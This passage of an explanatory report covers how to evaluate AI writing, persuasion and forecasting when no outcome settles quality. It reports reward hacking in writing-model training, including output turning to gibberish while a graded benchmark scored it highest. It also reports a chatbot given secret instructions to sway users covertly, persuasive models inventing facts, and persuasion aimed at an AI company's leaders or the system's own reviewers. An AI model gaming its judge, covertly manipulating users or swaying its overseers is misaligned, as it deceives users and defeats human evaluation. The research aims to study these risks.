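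Unlike reciprocal scoring, this test can reward the system for disagreeing with the panel. The organisers would have to keep its forecasts secret, or the experts might follow them. They would also have to check how accurate the panel's new forecasts were on questions that had resolved in the meantime, since experts can all move towards the same fashionable mistake. Consistency tests, which look for contradictions between a system's forecasts, could help rule out a poor forecaster but could not identify a superhuman one. A correct forecast would look like a mistake for the whole ten years if the experts stayed wrong until the event itself.

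## Writing that may be better than its judges can tell

By the end of 2036, everyone will know which forecasts about 2036 were right, but no later event settles whether a novel was good.

A claim that an AI system writes better than the best human writers could mean that most readers prefer its work, that expert readers do, or that its work sells more copies, wins more prizes, or will still have readers in fifty years. These measures often produce different rankings. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly while Herman Melville was alive, and critics began to treat it as a classic only about thirty years after his death. Lasting readership also depends on which books schools assign and publishers keep in print, and AI prose is too new for anyone to measure its lasting readership.

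### Short passages and blind readers

A fair comparison of human and AI writing has to hide who wrote each text. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people. Participants enjoyed a story less if they believed AI was involved, even when the text was identical.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three models, including GPT-4o, worked from instructions and examples. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

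Readers then chose the better of two unlabelled passages, one written by a human and one by an AI. The 28 MFA writers, who judged each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments in total. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passages.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI, odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI, odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI, win rate |
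|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

The MFA writers strongly disliked the passages the AI wrote when prompted, while general readers thought them better written than the human ones. Both groups preferred the AI's passages after it was fine-tuned.

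No outcome can show which group judged the prompted passages correctly. The MFA writers agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. But the writers may have learned the same taste from similar programmes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

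The two groups also gave different reasons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment with a smaller group of general readers. Those readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the MFA writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and what an image or sentence contributed to the meaning. Many of the writers lost confidence in their own judgment when they learned that some of the passages they had preferred came from AI.

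This is strong evidence that a model from 2024 could beat talented young writers at short imitations. It is much weaker evidence about the best writers, because a model could imitate Rushdie better than an MFA student can and still write worse than Rushdie. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports on an informal poll by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, in which readers preferred AI stories to stories by award-winning novelists. But the poll included only eight stories, each about 350 words long.

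General readers have favoured AI in other studies too. In *Bot or not*, 1,498 people each read and rated one story, and the AI-generated stories scored higher for quality and for how absorbing they were. The researchers told readers who had written the story, sometimes falsely, so the ratings were not blind. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the AI's advantage at 6 percent for quality and 8 percent for engagement. In earlier comparisons listed in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), ordinary readers also tend to prefer AI writing, while literary experts tend to prefer human writing.

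Longer texts may give human writers more of an advantage. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human translations, although they could not reliably tell which ones were human. But a translator doesn't have to invent a plot, so the result may not apply to original fiction.

### If only a tenth of readers can see the difference

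In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, and 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI chose the human passages as well as writing its own versions. This gave it an unusual advantage. With so many readers, the margin of error is only about a third of a percentage point, but 54 percent doesn't mean the AI's passages were only slightly better.

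Suppose a tenth of raters can see that one text is better, and always choose it. The other nine tenths see no difference and choose at random. The better text then wins

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 50% = 55%

of the comparisons. The size of the improvement doesn't appear in this calculation. The better text could be a little more graceful or the finest novel of the century, and it would still win 55 percent of the time as long as only a tenth of raters noticed.

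More generally, if a share *s* of raters see the difference and the rest guess, the win rate is (1 + *s*)/2. The quiz result of 54 percent would follow if 8 percent of readers saw a clear difference, or if every reader had a very slight preference for the AI's passages. Recruiting more readers would measure the 54 percent more precisely without distinguishing between these explanations. Many AI leaderboards convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, but a win rate of 55 percent becomes a lead of 35 points under either explanation.

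Organisers can separate the two cases by asking each rater to judge many pairs. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare 20 pairs of texts by the same two writers. If a tenth of them always see the difference, about 100 raters will choose the better writer at least 18 times. If instead every rater chooses that writer 55 percent of the time, only about one will do so at least 18 times. The organisers could then ask the 100 raters what they noticed.

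They still wouldn't know how large the improvement was. They also couldn't be sure it was an improvement, because the 100 might be responding to style, like the AI system choosing between two research plans. Expert readers are more likely to notice real differences, which is a good reason to recruit them. But if a text is better in a way that even experts can't see, they will have to guess, and it will win 50 percent of the time.

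### Sales and prizes

Sales show what readers will spend their own money on, independent of any panel's opinion. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the titles but 12.1 percent of sales, so on average they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text. Among the best-selling 5 percent of books, they made up only 10 percent. Their share of sales has grown from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

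These figures contain no evidence that AI novels outsell the best human ones, but the study could have missed some that do. In the earlier experiment with MFA writers, a leading detector caught 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. If novels from fine-tuned models escape detection as easily, the study would have counted the most skilful AI books as human. Sales also depend on covers, prices and advertising, and a publisher can earn more from forty mediocre novels than from one good one.

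Prize juries read closely and often don't know who wrote an entry, so a win for a story would be evidence of how well AI writes if someone could establish that AI wrote it. In 2026 an AI detector flagged a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, but Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that such tools are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. A detector also classified almost all of the Caine Prize-winning story as AI-written. LiFO's *Κέρδισε μεγάλο λογοτεχνικό βραβείο* (2026) reports that the story's author denies this and the organisers are investigating.

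Japan's Hoshi Award avoids the problem by allowing AI and asking entrants whether they used it. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 were partly AI-created, as were three of the four winning stories in the general division. If using AI didn't affect the chance of winning and was equally common in every division, there would be about a 4 percent chance that at least three of the four winners had used it. But one of the three apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Four winners are also too few to show much, and a person decided what to keep in each story.

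### Training a writer without an answer key

Developers who want a model to write better face the same difficulty, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. One solution is to train a second model as a judge. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, did this at the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. They selected about 10,000 pairs of texts from a larger collection in which each pair already had a label for the preferred text.
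2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote critiques of 1,000 of these pairs and scored both texts. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude agreed with its label whichever text came first, which left 500 pairs.
3. They trained the judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write similar critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the preferred text a higher score.
4. The writer, a separate copy of the same original model, produced a group of answers to one request. The program picked one answer at random as the reference, and the judge compared the others with it.
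5. Answers that beat the reference earned +1 and the rest earned −1. If nearly all the answers won or nearly all lost, the program discarded the group.

Since the reference comes from the writer's own latest answers, it improves as the writer does.

The judge was surprisingly weak, agreeing with the labels on 57.5 percent of pairs in a test of creative writing and 54.8 percent in a test of everyday writing, where guessing would give 50 percent. Its errors probably weren't independent, which limits how much combining its votes can help. Eight independent votes from a judge that is right 57.5 percent of the time would give the right majority about 66 percent of the time, counting a tie as half right, but eight votes from this judge reached only 59.2 percent. Either it kept making the same mistakes, or many of the labels were unreliable.

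Another solution is a rubric reward, in which a model checks each answer against a written list of criteria. In Zhao, Zu and colleagues' *Writer-R1* (2026), a model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for each writing request, merges them into five to eight, and describes what an answer in each score range should look like. The writing model is given the rubric before it starts, and its reward is the share of available points it earns.

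Rubrics and judge models both rely on the idea that recognising good writing is easier than producing it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this the generation–verification gap and define it for a single model. If *G* is the average quality of one attempt, and *V*ₙ is the average quality of the attempt that the model itself picks out of *N*, the gap is

*V*ₙ − *G*.

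A positive gap means that the model has some ability to tell good writing from bad that it isn't using when it writes. Motwani and colleagues found such a gap in two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the stories these models picked to be better than their average story, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

They then used the gap for training. A frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model compared eight of the writer's stories in pairs and rewarded each story by its share of wins, as Tong and colleagues' judge did with research ideas. The frozen copy began with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps, and the newest always counted for half of the reward.

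| Training method | Compared with | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | The same model before this training | 47 answers better, 106 equal, 13 worse | People |
| Pairwise judge | A model trained with an ordinary reward model | 28 better, 120 equal, 18 worse | People |
| Rubric for each request | The same 4-billion-parameter model before training | 0.863 against 0.681 | A 7-billion-parameter model |
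| Growing list of criteria | The same 4-billion-parameter model before training | Preferred 70.5% of the time | Three professional annotators |
| Growing list of criteria | An untrained model with 14 billion parameters | Preferred 27.9% of the time | GPT-5.2 |

An ordinary reward model scores each text on its own instead of comparing two. The pairwise judge's lead over it, 28 to 18, could easily be due to chance. The other human results are solid evidence that these methods improve a model's writing, but no comparison in the table involves a professional writer.

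### What model judges like

Reward models often favour length. Jia and colleagues trained one writing model with an ordinary reward model and another with a pairwise judge. The first produced answers about 45 percent longer and, on average, wrote seven times as much text explaining how well it had met the request. Order matters too, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60 percent of the time.

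Model judges also seem to favour AI prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. They found a clear difference on only two, both in the AI's favour, while a model judge strongly favoured the AI stories. In an extreme case from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), five model judges all preferred a story by GPT-5 to one by the older GPT-4o on all six measures, while people preferred GPT-4o's story on four. All seven readers found GPT-4o's story more empathetic.

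Model judges may prefer AI prose because they favor the stock phrases and predictable turns that models produce. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, makes a model's writing more predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

These faults matter more in training than in testing, because a model rewarded thousands of times will find whatever the judge overvalues. In one training run by Jia and colleagues, the answers turned into largely unreadable gibberish. WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a model, gave the trained writer 8.87 out of 10, the highest score of any model they tested.

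Motwani and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but GPT-5.2's preference for the stories did not consistently increase. The writing model repeated itself more, and some stories contained stray words in other languages. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising while overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

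### Above the judge's own level

Supporters of these methods reply that better design reduces the faults. The growing list of criteria changes the target before the writer can exploit it, and gains continued for more than 1,000 training steps. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge identifies how two answers differ, then writes criteria for that pair. A program combines the verdicts, so people can inspect each one, and separate checks enforce requirements such as a word limit.

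The evidence supports this reply as long as the judge can still recognise better writing. A frozen 4-billion-parameter judge helped train a writer whose stories people clearly preferred to the judge's own, so a judge's skill at writing does not limit what it can teach, though its skill at reading might. The referee models differed on how much the writer had improved. GPT-5.2's rubric score for the writer rose from 45.4 to 50.1 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0, although Claude chose the new stories in 59 percent of direct comparisons.

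Pairwise comparison could make the problem harder to notice once the writer's skill exceeds what the judge can assess. A judge that gives absolute scores might give every story full marks, and the developer would see that the reward was no longer informative. In a pairwise comparison, the judge must pick a winner even when it can't tell which story is better. If it then chose the longer story 60 percent of the time, training would make the stories longer without making them better, and the judge's verdicts would look as decisive as before.

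Better criteria don't remove this limit if human judgment is still the standard. Open Rubric System refined its general guidelines by checking how often the resulting verdicts matched human preferences on about 2,000 pairs. This has the same drawback as scoring research taste by experts' preferences.

Developers could test the reply by using a small model to train a much better writer. For example, they could use the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a 14-billion-parameter writer, whose stories already beat the small model's almost every time, and ask expert readers whether the training helped. Repeating this with increasingly strong writers would show when the judge stops being useful, and whether rubrics change that point. The experiment requires expert readers who are better judges than the small model, so nobody could repeat it with the best human critics in the model's place. There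 is also a mathematical limit on what a weaker judge can contribute.

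## Persuasion, where effects can be measured

Persuasion aims to change people's opinions, so researchers can measure a persuader's success by how much those opinions change, without asking anyone whether the arguments were good. Readers' opinions of a novel are only a proxy for its quality, and a fluent style can mislead them, but a persuader who wins people over with a fluent style has still succeeded.

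The feedback loop for persuasion is only minutes long, at least for short conversations, but people still often call persuasion hard to verify. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay about AI systems that gain power by winning people over, expects superhuman mathematics and programming to arrive long before superhuman persuasion. One of the commenter's reasons is that persuasion seems to have a long feedback loop.

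### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to talk with a persuader and others, the control group, to have a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions again. The effect of persuasion is

average answer after persuasion − average answer after the unrelated conversation,

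usually adjusted for the first answers.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the control group shows roughly how the other group would have answered without the persuasion. Some people also give an extreme answer partly by chance and a milder one the next time, which looks like persuasion if the persuader always argues against the first answer. The same drift happens in the control group, so comparing the groups corrects for it.

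Asking for people's views beforehand also means the experiment needs far fewer participants. If their first and second answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first removes a share *r*² of the variation in the second. With a correlation of 0.9, researchers need only 19 percent as many participants as they would without the adjustment.

This kind of test can also compare AI systems. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 responses or participants in total. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

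### Debaters and canvassers

To claim that an AI system is superhuman at persuasion, researchers need to compare it with expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI system.

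The human persuaders included world championship debaters, winners of an online persuasion tournament and professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues offered them cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters practised for about an hour and a half beforehand. After losing to the AI systems, some of them received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have said at key moments.

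In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The table compares the debaters with the AI systems.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
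| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They had a week to prepare, and the AI systems still beat them by 5.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual skill within their human groups had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so it is unlikely that a few brilliant persuaders matched the AI. A debater would have to be more than eight standard deviations above average to close a gap of 6 points. This is good evidence of superhuman ability at this task, but the small spread also suggests that unusual talent makes little difference in 14 minutes of typing to a stranger. The best salespeople, negotiators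 and politicians did not take part, and much of what they do depends on their voice, reputation or long relationships.

### Why the AI systems won

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems were more persuasive than people mainly because they supplied more information. An unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed people's minds. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, the AI's advantage over people was indistinguishable from zero.

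The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. The interface also hampered the human persuaders, who couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. But speed is a real advantage, as it is for a chess engine, and most online conversations don't limit an AI system to 55 words.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims did. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in another study, more persuasive models gave less accurate information. The psychologist David Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up. Changes in opinion would give a developer a reliable measure of persuasion, but a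 model trained on that measure might learn to lie.

### Money and signatures

People may say they have changed their minds without acting differently. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity.

People who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who talked with a canvasser. Judging by the published confidence interval, fewer than 300 people would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Because each conversation took about ten minutes, such a study would take far less time than building a strategic adviser's track record.

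However, a change of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign.

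In the first of these experiments, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on actions was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach. With only 15 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so opinions may still predict actions to some extent. Measuring the action directly is safer, which is easy for a petition but much harder for a secret ballot.

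### Eight weeks of hints

Most of these experiments pay people to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Paid conversations guarantee that people receive the message, but outside an experiment they may never raise the subject.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

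- The covert group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

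Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero. Detecting a true effect of 1 point at the usual statistical standards would take about 37,000 people.

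Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The covert instructions increased the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If that argument had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been

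0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

standard deviations, about five times the measured effect. The arguments people received were therefore weaker too. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is only suggestive, because participants' behaviour determined who was in this subgroup. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, which would have shown how long each effect lasted, but they cancelled the survey because the first covert effect was so small.

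A company could give its chatbot bolder instructions, but users might object. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

The result doesn't contradict the experiments with debaters. An AI system can be more persuasive in conversation than any tested human and still have little influence if such conversations rarely happen. A claim about superhuman ability concerns only how persuasive the system is in conversation, while a forecast about elections also depends on how often those conversations happen.

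### Years of conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the policy questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

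Measuring how much of a persuasive effect remains after several years is possible but expensive. An effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people to detect as one of 12.9 points, and people drop out of long studies.

Keeping a control group is a harder problem. If almost everyone talks to AI systems for years, researchers may not find comparable people who don't. AI users will also pass on what they have heard to friends in the control group, which makes the measured effect too small. Researchers could still randomly vary the arguments users get from their assistants, as Velez and colleagues did, but that would not measure how a decade of relying on assistants changes a whole society.

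### Persuading the person who decides

*Slightly super persuasion will do* considers a different kind of target, such as the chief executive of an AI company. It also suggests that an AI system could approach many people and concentrate on those who respond. Average effects are a poor guide to how well that strategy would work. If a system moved one person in 200 from 0 to 100 on the scale and had no effect on the others, the average would rise by only half a point, which most of the experiments above would not detect.

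Experiments with medical experts come closest to such settings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that advice from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when it lacked a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of the time when it had one. They judged themselves whether a source supported the advice, so those already inclined to agree with the advice may have been more likely to see support.

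Expertise doesn't make people immune. But these studies tested reliance on advice rather than deliberate persuasion, and the cases had known answers. A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty has advisers, rivals and more time, and the question may have no known answer. The minister also decides only once, so there is no control group. Role-playing exercises with former officials could include a control group, but they would lack the real consequences that might make an official more careful.

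### When persuasion changes the standard

Another commenter on the essay observes that cult leaders seem to change what their followers value, rather than just offer them a way to get what they already want. Suppose a woman says in January that giving her savings to a movement would be a disaster, and in June that it was the best decision of her life. A questionnaire would record the change, and a control group could show that the movement caused it. These measurements can't establish whether the persuasion was good for her, because it was bad by her January values and good by her June values. Asking her again after she has had time to reflect doesn't help if the persuader has shaped how she reflects.

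Even the size of a change in someone's views can become unclear. Someone might rate their support for "freedom" at 80 both before and after a year of conversations, but by the end use the word to mean obedience to a movement. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about specific acts, or by having the answers judged by people outside the experiment whom the persuader had not reached.

A milder version of the problem already appears when people judge whether a persuader is honest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Fact-checkers can supply an independent standard for those claims, but not for a change in what someone thinks is worth wanting.

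### Persuasion and research taste on the same list

Only some kinds of persuasion belong on a list of skills that no outcome can readily verify. Success at winning over strangers in a short conversation can be measured, and experiments have found AI systems ahead of the experts they tested. Persuading one official belongs on the list, for much the same reasons as strategic advice. Effects over years are mostly slow and expensive to measure. The case that persuasion can't be verified is strongest where the persuader changes the values that people would use to judge the result.

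If a participant in a persuasion experiment ends up supporting a bad policy, the experiment still correctly measures the persuader's success. Choosing research directions is harder to check, even in its ordinary form. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for instance, can be scored only against researchers' opinions.

Skill at persuasion can also make research taste harder to check. If a system is better than human experts at changing minds, reviewers may rate its research plan highly because it argued well. An organisation could measure this effect by giving the same plan to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and letting one group also talk with the system. A large gap between the groups' ratings would be a reason to keep the system away from the reviewers, but the organisation would still have to find out whether the plan was good.

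## What can stand in for a missing outcome

Keeping a persuasive AI system away from its reviewers removes one source of error, but it doesn't show whether the system's research plan is good. If the plan's results are years away, an organisation can ask weaker judges to assess the plan, look for contradictions in the system's answers, compare answers from several systems, or rely on the system's record at tasks with known results.

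### Judges weaker than the model

Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers to mark two better models. The first is right on the same 80 questions and 10 more. It disagrees with the judge on those 10, so it scores 90. The second is right on all 100, but it scores only 80 because it disagrees with the judge on all 20 of the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge will always reverse the ranking of models on yes-or-no questions if the models are right wherever the judge is right.

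Developers can correct a judge's bias by having experts mark a random sample of the same answers. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 90 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. The judge will then approve 82 percent of the model's answers. From the experts' marks, or true labels, the developer would learn that this figure is about 8 points too low and could add the 8 points back. But a few true labels may not be enough, even though the judge can mark millions of answers cheaply.

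Dorner and colleagues show that they are not. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even with unlimited verdicts, the developer needs at least

1 − *ρ*²

times as many true labels as without the judge. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels. The example above shows why. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the judge catches 90 of them, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 right answers. Half of its rejections are false alarms.

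The table applies the formula to this model, assuming that the developer would need 1,000 true labels without a judge.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good with right and wrong answers | 80% | 832 |
| Equally good with right and wrong answers | 90% | 610 |
| Never approves a wrong answer | 90% | 556 |
| Equally good with right and wrong answers | 99% | 103 |

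The last judge escapes the limit because it makes far fewer mistakes than the model. That is possible when checking is much easier than doing, as with a sudoku. The proof also makes these assumptions:

- Every answer is simply right or wrong. A similar limit applies to the standard correction method when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict.
- The experts mark a random sample. Choosing the sample more cleverly may help somewhat.
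- The corrected score is right on average.
- The judge is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model. The limit therefore doesn't cover tasks that the model fails more than half of the time.

The result applies to human judges too. Suppose an AI system's research plans are better than leading scientists' plans 60 percent of the time, and reviewers pick the better plan 60 percent of the time. Each true label requires carrying out both plans. The reviewers' verdicts would reduce the number of true labels needed by only about 4 percent, so the organisation would still have to do nearly all the work it wanted to avoid.

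### Finding errors without knowing the answer

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a country will hold a referendum by 2036 and, when asked separately, a 45 percent chance that it won't. The two probabilities should sum to 100 percent but sum to 115. The extra 15 percentage points must come from errors in the two forecasts, so at least one is off by 7.5 points or more. Anyone could profit from this by selling the model a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the referendum happens and another for 45 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects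 $1.15 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure ten types of contradiction. In the simulated market they use, forecasts of *a* for an event and *b* for its negation allow a profit of

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45, which sum to 1.15, score 0.024 on this measure, and any score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.16 have the same sum but score about 0.10, because the measure is stricter when a forecaster is nearly certain.

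Leading models still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave to an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but were typically off by about 0.22 (an average squared gap of 0.047). One reason is that developers usually put each question to a model separately, so, as *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out, nothing forces the answers to agree.

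The size of the contradictions also sets a minimum for a forecaster's avoidable error. If two forecasts should sum to 1 but miss by *d*, their Brier scores must be worse than a perfect forecaster's by at least *d*²/4 on average. For GPT-5.1 that minimum is about 0.012, slightly more than the average penalty for forecasting 70 percent when the true chance is 80 percent.

Failing a consistency test does not show that a system is worse than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, on positions that should have equal value, such as a board and its mirror image. It was usually consistent. In one position from a master-level game, though, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, then 0 percent after Black played the move it had recommended. At least one of those evaluations was badly wrong, yet the engine is still superhuman. A contradiction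 shows that a system makes errors, but the system can still be better than the best people unless its errors are large or frequent enough to cancel its advantage.

Passing a consistency check shows even less. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its negation, but it has no skill. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, it removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score became 4 percent worse. This can happen because a contradiction doesn't show which forecast to change. Moving the referendum forecasts to 62.5 and 37.5 percent makes them sum to 100 percent, but if the true chance is 70 percent, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it less accurate.

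Contradictions can still help developers improve a forecaster. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. Contradictions fell by 82 to 90 percent and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent.

Consistency might stand in for accuracy on long-range questions, but the evidence is mixed. Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that handled conditional probabilities more consistently also tended to forecast better, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. When the check was consistency between an event and its negation, the correlation with accuracy was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. The correlations may partly reflect stronger models doing better at both, and making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably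 make it more accurate. The easiest checks may also be becoming less useful, since most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two of them. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so researchers can soon test whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

Consistency tests also work on advice. If an AI adviser recommends opening shops in Poland at a high rent but not at a lower one, with everything else equal, a judge can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing anything about Polish shoppers.

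### Answers that help predict other answers

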